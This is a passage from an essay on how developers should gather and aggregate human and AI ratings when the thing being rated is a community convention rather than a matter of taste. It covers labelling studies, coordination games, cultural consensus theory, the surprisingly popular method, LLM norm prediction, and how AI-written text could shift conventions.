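Coyne recommends a simple majority verdict when raters supply evidence about an objective fact, but a percentage when they supply evidence about a community's standards, because the developer wants to learn how divided the community is. That is good advice for the date, but a percentage is less useful for a comma that the *Bluebook* plainly requires, because the share of lawyers who approve a citation doesn't measure how correct it is.

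### Better signs of a convention

People who share a convention correct each other. A colleague who sees a missing page number will point it out, and the lawyer who left it out will usually add it. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of research on child development, notes that people enforce even arbitrary conventions when the breach does not affect them, which suggests that they care about the group's way of doing things. But a protest isn't always a correction. In some experiments, young children see an action and object when a puppet does it differently, and *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that they may only be upset because something unfamiliar happened. Adults also complain about each other's taste in music. The response to a complaint matters more than the complaint itself, because someone who accepts a correction fixes the mistake, while someone who is told that her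 favourite song is dreadful may keep playing it.

People also defer to a manual or an expert about conventions. A lawyer who is sure about a comma will change her mind when a colleague shows her the rule in the manual. A diner may ask a wine waiter for advice, but if she dislikes the wine he recommends, his expertise doesn't make it a good choice for her. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item, so that a developer can see whether they deferred to the text or based their verdict on something else.

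The most direct sign of the difference is that people answer "What do you like?" and "What is done here?" differently. Many lawyers would say of a citation rule that they dislike it and that it is still the rule. Even small children seem to treat norms and preferences as different reasons. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children chose the items they preferred, then heard somebody recommend others. They gave up their own choice more often when the recommendation was presented as what people do than as a personal preference, whether the speaker was an adult or another child. According to a short summary in *Pandora's Box*, about three quarters of the children kept their original choice, so one person's word about a norm often wasn't enough to change it.

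None of these signs is decisive. A lawyer who happens to love the *Bluebook* will give the same answer to both questions, and a developer will then have to look at whether lawyers correct each other.

### How the wording of a question changes the labels

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) drew a related distinction about labelling training data. They call annotation descriptive when raters give their own views, and prescriptive when raters apply a single view set out in written guidelines. They thought developers could reasonably want either, but that many datasets did neither properly because nobody had decided which to use.

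To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 for the personal question and 0.78 with detailed guidelines. It was only 0.15 for the control group, so asking about criteria did not raise agreement when people lacked detailed guidelines.

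This distinction differs slightly from the one between taste and convention. People who disagree about whether a post is hateful usually think the other side is mistaken, which they wouldn't think if they disagreed about whether a sonnet is good. A company can also write guidelines that nobody outside it accepts. Agreement of 0.78 shows that people can apply written guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines describe any community's standard.

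Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people answer differently when asked whether something breaks a rule than when asked only whether it has the features the rule prohibits. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they had 20 people judge each of 2,000 images or texts in each of two ways. Some people only said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if any feature was. Others read the rule and said directly whether the image or text violated it.

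People who judged violations directly found fewer of them than the feature labels implied, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the feature labelers about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the gap. AI models trained on the feature labels found too many violations when tested against people's direct verdicts. The loss of accuracy was comparable to corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

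Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. They treat the direct verdicts as the target because automated systems are supposed to reproduce such verdicts. But the codes were fictional and the raters belonged to no community that had adopted them, so the experiment can't show which verdicts were correct. Whether a verdict is correct depends on the kind of standard. If a school's policy sets a limit in grams of sugar, a lenient rater who passes a meal above the limit is wrong. Etiquette has no such text, so a greeting is a breach only if the people concerned would treat it as one.

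This matters for rubrics, which also derive a verdict from separate features. A criterion such as "the greeting is informal" may penalize a greeting that no judge would mind. For etiquette, it would be safer to ask people from the reference community whether the greeting is acceptable, and then why.

### Separating mistakes from real differences

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) emphasises that mistakes and real differences between raters often occur in the same set of labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates them by discarding logically inconsistent labels as errors and keeping differences that leave the ranking of two answers intact, as when one rater calls the worse answer "normal" and another calls it "bad". This is a cautious way to clean data, but it treats only mild disagreement as real. In a taste task, someone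 who prefers the other answer outright may be just as sincere.

Chew and colleagues examined whether people who depart from a consensus stand by their judgments on review. In the data they used, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their labels. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items than for other items. But when they counted only labels that were later rejected by the people who had given them, ambiguous items had somewhat fewer errors. People who had departed from the consensus on an ambiguous item often stood by their reading.

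Chew and colleagues conclude that a model with individual truths describes this task better than one with a single shared truth, but their figures look more mixed. Differences between items were nearly as large as differences in how strict the reviewers were (variances of 0.94 and 1.16), and much larger than any tendency of particular pairs to see things the same way (0.23). A strict reviewer may have the same standard as a lenient one but demand more before saying yes. There were also only four reviewers, and Chew and colleagues warn that two people may agree consistently just because they share a bad habit.

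In a convention task, a rater can stand by a label and still be wrong. A lawyer who has misremembered a comma rule for years will give the same wrong answer two months later. To find out why she disagrees, a developer could first ask her again, which would catch a slip, and then show her the page in the manual, which would catch a misconception. If she still disagrees after reading it, she may be interpreting an unclear rule differently or following another community's practice.

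### Scoring a wedding toast

Many tasks combine convention and taste. Suppose a man asks an AI model to write a toast for his sister's wedding. At many weddings, the speaker says who he is, speaks well of both spouses, doesn't mention their former partners, and ends by asking the guests to raise their glasses. Whether the toast should be funny or sentimental is mostly a matter of the couple's taste. How they met is a matter of fact, and a model that invents a story about it has failed, whatever the guests think.

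Suppose two drafts of a toast get the facts right. Draft A does everything a toast should, but the couple would find it dull. Draft B has a running joke they would love, but it barely mentions Omar and never invites anyone to drink.

| | Form (out of 10) | Couple's liking (out of 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Draft B | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

The average makes the drafts look equally good and doesn't show the developer how to improve either. The separate scores show that A needs better jokes and B needs a proper ending. The two scores also need different raters. Five people who often attend weddings in the couple's community can judge the form by majority vote. For the other score, the developer needs to know what Nina and Omar like, and since the toast is a surprise, the best available source may be her brother's guess.

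Coyne mainly recommends dividing annotation in this way, with a suitable procedure for each dimension. The developer still has to decide how to use the two scores. She could require a minimum score for form and then choose the draft the couple would like best, because a good joke can't replace the invitation to drink. But the minimum shouldn't rule out a toast for a trivial breach that the couple would happily overlook.

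The two parts can't be completely separated. By convention, a toast shouldn't humiliate the couple, but whether a story about their disastrous first date would humiliate them depends on how they feel about it. In Epstein's terms, the community's acceptance anchors the rule, and the couple's feelings help ground whether this toast breaks it. The developer can learn the rule from wedding-goers, but she needs someone who knows Nina and Omar to judge whether the story is safe.

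### Is the difference only one of degree?

Someone might object that every task lies somewhere on a scale between convention and taste. In Chew and colleagues' formula, the personal difference δ can be zero, small or large, so a task can be more or less a matter of taste. People also learn their tastes from those around them. A reader who enjoys a shift of thought after the eighth line of a sonnet probably wouldn't if she had never read a sonnet.

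The level of agreement on a question doesn't determine whether the dissenters can be mistaken. Suppose 95% of lawyers say that a citation needs a year, and 95% of users prefer a short answer about the time in Tokyo. The dissenting lawyers can open the *Bluebook* and find a reason to change their verdict, but the poll gives users who want three paragraphs no reason to change theirs.

In a taste task, the developer wants to measure how much people enjoy something. Defenders of standards in art might reply that people can be mistaken about taste too, as in a story David Hume retold in his 1757 essay on the subject. Two men tasted wine from a cask, and one noticed a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughed at them until someone emptied the cask and found a key on a leather strap. The tasters were right about what was in the wine, but that doesn't mean another drinker who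 enjoyed it was wrong about enjoying it.

The objection is stronger where a convention is still forming. Some people find it curt to end a text message with a full stop, and others have never heard of the idea. People also disagree about whether to correct a friend who does it. It may be indeterminate whether using the full stop is a mistake, and asking more raters won't settle it.

The degree of agreement also matters when a developer decides whether to personalise answers. If tastes split 95 to 5, personalising pleases more people than giving everyone the majority's answer only if the model guesses each person's preference correctly more than 95% of the time. The developer may sensibly give everyone the same answer, as she would with a convention, but she would have no grounds for marking the 5% of raters who prefer the other answer as wrong.

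## Estimating a convention from raters and from AI models

A developer who has decided that something is a matter of convention still has to word the question for her raters. Suppose she wants to know whether guests in a certain social circle should send a thank-you note after a dinner party. She could ask members of the circle:

- Do you think guests ought to send a note?
- How many guests actually send one?
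- How many people in the circle think guests ought to send one?

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her theory of norms on the differences between such questions, in works such as *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014). A member's own view of what guests ought to do is a personal belief. Her view of what other people do is an empirical expectation, and her view of what they think one ought to do is a normative expectation. A review of Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that, in her account, people prefer to follow a norm if they have certain expectations about others. Drivers keep right because they expect others to, and they would do so even if nobody disapproved of those who didn't. But writing a note takes effort, and a guest who would rather not bother may need to believe that other people think she should. She can believe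 this and write the note even if she personally thinks the notes are pointless.

Suppose 80 of the circle's 100 members find the notes a nuisance, but nearly everyone believes that most of the others expect them. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If the developer asks only about personal beliefs, she will conclude that guests needn't write, but asking only about normative expectations will lead her to conclude that they must. An AI model that advises guests should probably tell them to write, because people in the circle act on their expectations. But the practice might not survive the publication of her survey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* says that self-fulfilling expectations support norms, and that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. The developer can detect an unpopular norm only if she asks about both beliefs and expectations.

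Not everyone agrees that we should start with expectations. *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* (Kelly and Davis, 2017) contrasts Bicchieri's account with one based on the psychological mechanisms by which people acquire and pass on norms. People who have internalized a norm so deeply that they would follow it whatever others did may also assume that everyone else shares it. If they do, the answers they give the developer about the circle would mostly reflect their own views.

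### Paying people to match each other

Raters asked to guess what others think may give their own opinion instead, because that is easier. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), address this by paying for accurate guesses. People read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end of the session, the experimenter picks one action at random and pays a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone who gave it the most common rating. A rater who disagrees with the norm is therefore more likely to earn the bonus if she gives the rating she expects most others to give.

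The raters are playing a coordination game, like Ana and Ben with their citation formats, except that no rating pays more than another if everybody chooses it. They need something to make one rating stand out, and Krupka and Weber expect a shared norm to do that. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because raters might have chosen it just for being in the middle.

Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people through three American universities and asked them to rate how appropriate different actions were in two versions of a simple game. In one version, one player receives $10, the other receives nothing, and the first decides how much to give. In the other, both start with $5, and one player can either give money or take it. Both versions allow the same final divisions. On a scale from −1 to 1, raters gave an average of 0.14 to giving $4 in the first version, which leaves the deciding player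 with $6 and the other with $4. They gave an average of −0.09 to taking $1 in the second, which produces the same division. The most common rating was "somewhat appropriate" for giving the $4 and "somewhat inappropriate" for taking the $1.

These ratings helped predict how the behaviour of a separate group of people, who played for real money, would differ between the two versions. Across several experiments, people seemed willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than inappropriate. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something that influences behaviour, and not just what people think is the polite answer.

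But the payment rewards agreement, even when the raters agree on a mistake. In the circle with the unpopular notes, everyone could collect the bonus by calling a missing note inappropriate, without discovering that most of the others didn't mind. The result also depends on who the raters are. If engineers have to match each other's ratings of "Hey Judge" as a greeting, they will reveal what engineers expect other engineers to say, which may differ from what judges think.

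A rater's personal stake may matter less. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014), a follow-up with the same main title, used the method with decision-makers, recipients and people outside the game. All three groups reported much the same norms, which suggests a developer need not exclude raters just because a norm benefits them.

### Finding the answers and the experts together

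Taking the most common rating counts a careless rater's vote as much as an expert's. Cultural consensus theory gives more weight to people who know more, and can identify them without an answer key. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed it for anthropologists, who often have to learn about a culture from people who contradict one another. They start from the idea that tennis players will agree with each other about tennis more than non-players will, because players know the answers and people who are guessing agree only by chance.

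For yes/no questions, the theory assumes that each question has one right answer for the whole group and that raters answer independently. It also assumes that a rater has the same probability of knowing the answer to each question, called her competence, *D*. When she doesn't know, she guesses yes or no with equal probability.

Take two raters with competences D₁ and D₂. With probability D₁D₂, both know the answer and therefore agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. Their overall rate of agreement, *M*, is therefore

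M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2,

which rearranges to

D₁D₂ = 2M − 1.

The right-hand side is the two raters' agreement corrected for chance. It is 0 if they agree on half the questions and 1 if they agree on all of them, and it equals the product of their competences. Estimating each competence separately takes at least three raters, because with only two, a corrected agreement of 0.36 could come from competences of 0.6 and 0.6 or of 0.9 and 0.4.

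Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess each say whether 200 citations are in the correct form. Ruth and Sam agree on 172, Ruth and Tess on 145, and Sam and Tess on 140. The corrected agreements are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying Ruth's two figures and dividing by the one that doesn't involve her leaves the square of her competence:

0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81.

Ruth's competence is therefore 0.9. Dividing her agreement with each of the others by 0.9 gives 0.8 for Sam and 0.5 for Tess. This method estimates all three competences without consulting the *Bluebook*.

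The developer can now weigh their answers. Because guesses are right half the time, a rater with competence *D* is right with probability (1 + *D*)/2, which is 0.95 for Ruth, 0.90 for Sam and 0.75 for Tess. Suppose Ruth says no to a citation and the others say yes. If the right answer is yes, the chance of this pattern is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.03375. If it is no, the chance is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.02375. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes is

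0.03375 / (0.03375 + 0.02375) = 0.59.

The majority answer is more probable, but by so little that somebody should check the citation again. If Tess's competence had been 0.3, the probability of yes would have fallen to 0.47, and Ruth's answer would have outweighed the other two.

With more raters, there are more pairs than unknowns, so a computer looks for the competences that best fit all the pairs. Romney and colleagues tried this with 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. The method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It got one question wrong, whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most students wrongly thought so. With only four students, two good and two poor, it still recovered 37.

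The method needs few raters if they know the subject. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of yes/no questions with 99% confidence, while 23 are needed if the average is 0.5. A developer could therefore learn a lot from a dozen lawyers about a convention that most lawyers know. The method is unsuitable for finding out which poem users like, because it treats every difference between raters as ignorance. Romney and colleagues say that preferences need a different kind of model.

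### When one sample contains two conventions

Raters who answer questions on the same subject may not share one set of answers. To check for this, Romney and colleagues put the corrected agreements in a table with a row and a column for each rater. If there is one culture, every entry is roughly the product of two raters' competences, so a single list of competences explains the whole table. Each eigenvalue of the table measures how much of the pattern one such list can explain. One large eigenvalue followed by much smaller ones suggests a single culture, provided that every rater's estimated competence is positive. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives the usual rule of thumb that the largest eigenvalue should be at least three times the next.

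Data from a town in Guatemala illustrate the check. When 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious, one factor accounted for 69% of the variation in the table and the next for only 8%. When people classified the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the two largest factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 respondents had negative values on the first. Even the other 12 didn't share a single set of answers. Romney and colleagues concluded that there was no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies to estimate.

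The check can miss subcultures that agree on most points. Suppose half the raters are American and half British, and they judge 100 points of form in business letters. Each rater has a competence of 0.8 in their own convention. The two conventions give the same answer on 90 of the points and opposite answers on the other ten, such as the order of day and month. Within each group, the corrected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Between the groups, it is 0.64 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.51. Apart from chance variation, the largest eigenvalue is nine times the next, so the panel easily passes the check for a single culture.

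More generally, with two groups of the same size and competence, the ratio is *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of questions on which their conventions agree. The groups will pass the three-to-one rule once they agree on 75% of the questions. If the panel has six Americans and four Britons, the American answer will usually win on the ten disputed points, and the British raters will look slightly less competent than they are. A developer can guard against this by checking whether the same raters always side together on the questions that divide the panel.

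Newer versions of the theory estimate the groups from the responses. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, applied one to a survey that asked 2,105 American adults 62 questions about the risks, benefits and regulation of AI. The model sorted the respondents into four groups, of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One of the smaller groups was consistently more positive than the others, and another was consistently more negative. That pattern could also arise if people differed only in how optimistic they are, so finding four groups isn't strong evidence that America has four cultures of opinion about AI.

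The original theory treats each question separately, so raters have to answer every new one. Gürkan and Suchow also addressed this problem in their earlier work on groups with incompatible answers. Their version describes each item by a list of numbers from a trained neural network, which places similar items close together, so it can predict a group's answer about an item that nobody has rated. They tested it on subjects that included humour, the healthiness of foods and the riskiness of hazards, and report that it generalised well. A developer could use the same approach to predict ratings for thousands of greetings from a few hundred rated ones, though the network might place an unusual greeting close to ordinary ones even if it is rude.

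### When most raters are wrong

Cultural consensus theory assumes that the answer competent people converge on is the right one. McCoy and Prelec describe a method that drops this assumption. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is the state's largest city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% of people say yes and expect 80% of others to agree with them. The 35% who say no know about Harrisburg, but they also know that it's an easy mistake to make, and they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is then

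0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%.

Only 65% actually said yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct. The method works here because people who know the right answer can often predict that others will get it wrong, while those who get it wrong don't realize there is a mistake to predict.

The eigenvalue check wouldn't have revealed the problem. In one of McCoy and Prelec's experiments, people judged a statement of this kind about the most populous city in each of the fifty states. The largest eigenvalue was 3.32 times the next, just enough for the answers to pass as coming from a single culture. McCoy and Prelec's own model, which builds on the same idea, performed well compared with several others on seven datasets, including ones on state capitals, art prices and skin lesions.

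The method suits some questions about conventions better than others. If nearly every brief copies the same wrong starting page for a well-known decision, for example, the method could identify the right one, because the few lawyers who have looked it up know that most of their colleagues haven't.

The surprisingly popular method can go wrong if the question is whether the community accepts something at all. Suppose 60% of judges say they accept "Hi" at the start of an email, but the judges predicted 70% on average. The surprisingly popular answer is that "Hi" is unacceptable. Yet the judges who said no are reporting what they themselves accept, not a fact that the others overlooked. The judges have merely overestimated how many of their colleagues accept "Hi". In Epstein's terms, the method can help find out whether a case satisfies a rule already in force, but it shouldn't overrule the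 people whose acceptance puts the rule in force.

### Asking an AI model what people accept

All these methods need raters who know the convention. A language model might know it too, because it has learned from more letters, etiquette columns and complaints about rudeness than any rater could read. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario had about 40 ratings. The models had to estimate the average rating that Americans would give.

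GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average rating by a mean of 0.68 points. All 555 participants were further from the average rating on the scenarios they had rated. When Strimling and colleagues rounded the model's estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still beat 553 participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of participants, even after rounding. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

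The comparison has a weakness, because the models predicted the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose three people rate a scenario 5, 7 and 9, and all of them know that the average is 7. Two of them are still 2 points away from it, while a model that answers 7 makes no error. The participants might have done much better if they had also been asked to predict the average.

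Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate how appropriate something is are mostly reporting a norm they think others share, not a personal preference, so each rating is already an estimate of the common standard. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since somebody who enjoys singing on the bus can still recognise that it's inappropriate. But they support it partly with research on pluralistic ignorance, which also shows that a person's own view can differ from the view she attributes to others. A participant may well have rated some behaviour by her own view. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that a direct comparison would give people and models the same task. Krupka and Weber's payments would be a good way to make people take that task seriously.

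However, a developer who wants to use a model as a grader needs it to be accurate, not better than people. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. GPT-5's accounted for 91%, but they were further off on average (0.81 points). GPT-5 was better at putting the scenarios in order but worse at placing them on the scale. It might therefore be better at judging which of two greetings is more polite, and GPT-4.5 better at judging whether a greeting reaches a required score.

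The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Strimling and colleagues compared the errors of each pair of models across the scenarios, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, and found correlations from 0.29 to 0.60. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more appropriate than people did, perhaps because films and novels make it seem more welcome than it is to others in the theater. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, possibly because their ratings reflected reading a novel while people were thinking of hymns and scripture.

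This limits what a developer gains by averaging several models. If the errors of four models were equally large and independent, the typical error of their average would be half that of one model. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, close to the average that Strimling and colleagues found, the variance of the average error is (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625 times that of one model. The typical error then falls by only 21%, and adding more such models could not reduce it by more than about 29%.

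Shared errors can also distort the results of cultural consensus theory, which assumes that raters agree only because they know the answers or happen to make the same guess. Suppose three AI judges get the same 10% of yes/no questions wrong. They always agree, so the method estimates each judge's competence as 1, when it should be 0.8. It then assigns as much confidence to the wrong answers as to the right ones.

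### Survey answers that aren't about conventions

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used cultural consensus theory to compare models with people in ten countries. They took 146 questions on 12 subjects from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Ten models answered the questions on behalf of each country, using six differently worded prompts, for 60 sets of answers per country. Because many questions have answers on a scale, they used a version of the theory based on correlations between respondents' answers.

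For each subject, they checked how often the models' consensus matched that of the people surveyed. They also measured how much of the variation in each group a single factor explained, which indicates how closely its members follow one pattern. The table gives the results for three subjects. The first figure in each cell is for the five more ethnically diverse countries (including the United States and Malaysia), and the second is for the five less diverse ones (including Japan and Germany).

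| Subject | Questions with the same consensus answer | Variation explained by one factor, models minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80%; 88% | +0.228; +0.121 |
| Science and technology | 36%; 48% | +0.202; +0.150 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44%; 36% | −0.031; −0.305 |

On corruption, the models mostly gave the same answers as people but more uniformly, a pattern Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models were also more uniform than people, but they mostly settled on different answers. On well-being, at least in the less diverse countries, the models did not form as coherent a consensus as people did.

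Some of the inflation may come from the prompts, most of which asked how "someone from" a country would answer. A model may reasonably treat that as a request for the typical answer. If sixty Germans each guessed the typical German answer, their answers would also be more uniform than if they spoke for themselves. The finding still matters for grading, because a judge that always compares answers with the typical one may mark down a less common answer that people in the country would accept.

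Many of the survey's questions also have nothing to do with conventions. Some ask how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food or felt unsafe from crime at home, and others ask whether she belongs to a trade union or thinks science makes life easier. A Peruvian who has never gone hungry is not mistaken about Peruvian culture, even if most of her neighbours have, and the same is true of a German who distrusts science. But a method that scores people by their closeness to a consensus will give both of them a low competence score. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high score means agreement with the majority, not better cultural knowledge.

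To learn about a convention from such a survey, a researcher would have to change the questions. Asking whether colleagues would object if a civil servant accepted a bottle of wine from an applicant comes closer to measuring a norm than asking how many civil servants are corrupt, which measures what people believe about civil servants. A model could predict the answers to one question well and the other poorly, so its score on a survey of values is weak evidence that it can grade etiquette.

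### What an AI judge can claim

An AI judge may be able to estimate a convention from written text, as a well-read foreigner might learn when Americans consider it rude to use a phone. Strimling and colleagues tested this only for the United States, where the models could draw on a great deal of written English. Their results support it for everyday behaviour there. An AI judge's verdict, like a human rater's, is only evidence of what a community accepts.

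The claim also has to allow for errors that other models share. A second AI judge may not catch them, and training on the verdicts could pass them on to another model. A developer who saves money by sending people only the cases on which her AI judges disagree could miss them too. For example, all four of Strimling and colleagues' models rated mumbling at the movies between 1.04 and 1.92, close enough that the case would not have gone to a human rater. People gave it an average of 4.00, perhaps because mumbling is the most considerate way to say something there.

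She should therefore also send people a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. If the models share a mistake in 5% of those cases, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. These people should belong to the reference community and should answer before they see the models' answers.

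## How AI output could change a convention

An AI judge can estimate what a community accepts because its developers trained it on text by members of that community. But people now write some of that text with AI models, and others learn how to write by reading it. A model could therefore help change the conventions for greetings, formats or genres that graders later use to judge its output.

### From an AI draft to a norm

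In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) use philosophy and sociology to work out how AI text could become a norm and what would count as evidence that it had. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new data.

A model first produces possible wordings for a task, and people accept some and reject others by the standards they already have. People or institutions may then adopt a wording in what they later write, say or require. The wording persists if others copy it or an institution keeps it on file. It may eventually change people's expectations, because familiar wording comes to seem appropriate.

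Liapis and Panagopoulos illustrate this with schools. Suppose a teacher uses a model to generate criteria for marking history essays, and one of them is that an essay should close with a paragraph on "broader implications". She likes the idea and uses it in her feedback. Her colleagues borrow it, and the school adds it to the marking scheme. A student who ends with her best piece of evidence now loses marks. Nobody involved needs to know that the criterion came from a model, and the teacher herself may forget.

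To distinguish a norm from a form that is merely common, Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three marks:

- people correct departures from the form;
- people expect others to use it and believe that others expect it of them;
- an institution codifies it, for example in a template, a style guide or a marking scheme.

The closing paragraph in the school has all three marks. By contrast, many emails begin "I hope this finds you well", but hardly anyone would correct an email that didn't. According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, there is no systematic evidence yet that any form derived from AI has acquired these marks.

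The three marks are not equally reliable. A company's template can include a sentence that nobody would miss. Liapis and Panagopoulos also count automated checks as correction, but a program that underlines a phrase has not created a norm if everybody ignores it. Correction by people who would accept being corrected themselves seems the best evidence of the three.

Conventions also change without AI, so a researcher has to compare what people write now with what they would have written if nobody had used AI text. If "Hi" has risen from 40% to 50% of greetings in business emails but would have reached 47% anyway, AI accounts for three of the ten percentage points. Researchers can't observe the 47%, so they have to estimate it by extending earlier trends or by looking at similar groups that use AI less.

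This comparison shows no effect if a model writes "Dear" exactly as often as its users would have, even if half of all letters now get their "Dear" from a model. Liapis and Panagopoulos say that AI is then reproducing the convention rather than transforming it, and that only records of where the text came from would reveal this. The source matters because a later version of the model might default to "Hi", and by then many of its users might accept whatever greeting it wrote.

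### A worked illustration

An invented example shows how the effects could add up. Suppose lawyers keep shared notes in which they can use an old citation format or a new one, and no manual says which. The new format has a 5% share. In each period, AI text replaces 10% of the notes, and it uses the new format 60% of the time. The rest of the notes stay as they are. After one period, the new format's share is

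0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%.

After *t* periods, it is

60% − 55% × 0.9^*t*.

| Period | Share of the new format |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 27.5% |
| 6 | 30.8% |
| 7 | 33.7% |
| 10 | 41% |

The share never rises by more than 5.5 points in a period, but after ten periods it is eight times its original size. Liapis and Panagopoulos make the more general point that small but sustained uptake can have a large cumulative effect. They also stress that generation alone is not enough. If the lawyers deleted every AI draft, the share would stay at 5% however many drafts the models produced.

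So far, no lawyer has decided to change formats. But if the payoffs are the 2 and 1 of Ana and Ben's game, a lawyer does better by switching once more than a third of her colleagues use the new format. If a format's share of the notes is also the chance that a colleague uses it, the new format passes that threshold in period seven. From then on, lawyers who never use AI have a reason to switch, and the change no longer depends on the models. If the profession gave up AI in period six, lawyers would have reason to go back to the old format, but by period eight giving up AI would no longer give them that reason.

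The threshold depends on how the two formats compare. If they were equally good, lawyers would gain by switching only when more than half their colleagues had done so, which would take until period 17. If the payoffs were reversed, so that the new format was worth 1 and the old one 2, the threshold would be two thirds. AI text that used the new format 60% of the time could never raise the new format's share that high. But if AI text used it 80% of the time, the new format would pass the threshold in period 17, despite being worse. The lawyers could then be stuck with it, since none of them would gain by switching back alone.

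### Few models, many templates

In the illustration, all the AI text favours the same format. Liapis and Panagopoulos expect something similar when many people use the same few models, because those people's separate choices then push a convention in one direction. People's own inventions vary more and may cancel each other out.

The number of models can greatly affect how far AI text spreads a format. Suppose the lawyers had six equally popular models, each with a different favourite format. One model uses our new format 60% of the time, and the other five each use it 5% of the time, as the lawyers did at the start. On average, AI text would use the new format about 14% of the time, so it could not raise the format's share above that.

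Institutions can greatly speed up the process. If a bar association put the new format into a template that produced 30% of all notes, the format's share would jump from 5% to 33.5% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05). It would pass the one-third threshold at once, whereas AI drafts took seven periods to do so. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe three ways such forms spread between institutions. A rule may require them, an institution unsure what to write may copy a successful one, or staff may learn them in professional training.

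Developers have a different kind of power, since they influence which wordings people can choose from in a model's output. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that users rarely know how developers selected the training data or adjusted the model.

Liapis and Panagopoulos think that people often accept AI wording out of habit rather than after weighing it up. They expect people to accept more of it when time is short. For example, a lawyer with five minutes will probably keep a format she dislikes, though she might have changed it if she had an hour.

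### When people avoid what sounds like AI

People may also turn against a form once they associate it with AI. Liapis and Panagopoulos mention that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts after critics publicised it as typical of ChatGPT. Writers may come to avoid such words to show that they write well without help.

This could stop the process in the illustration. If lawyers changed half of the new-format citations in AI text back to the old format, AI text would use the new format only 30% of the time. The new format's share would then level off below one third, and lawyers would never have a reason to adopt it themselves.

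But people can only avoid forms that they notice, and "delve" is easier to spot than a habit of putting the counter-argument in the second-to-last paragraph. Avoidance can also change a convention in the other direction, by turning an acceptable word into a mistake. If editors begin to strike out "delve" because it sounds like a machine, AI will have helped to make the word a mistake even though people rejected the AI's usage.

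Some people would be worse off if they avoided AI wording. For those who never learned the official style of complaints and applications, a model may be the easiest way to write a letter that an office will take seriously. Liapis and Panagopoulos worry that these people's writing will depend most on whatever the models produce as standard.

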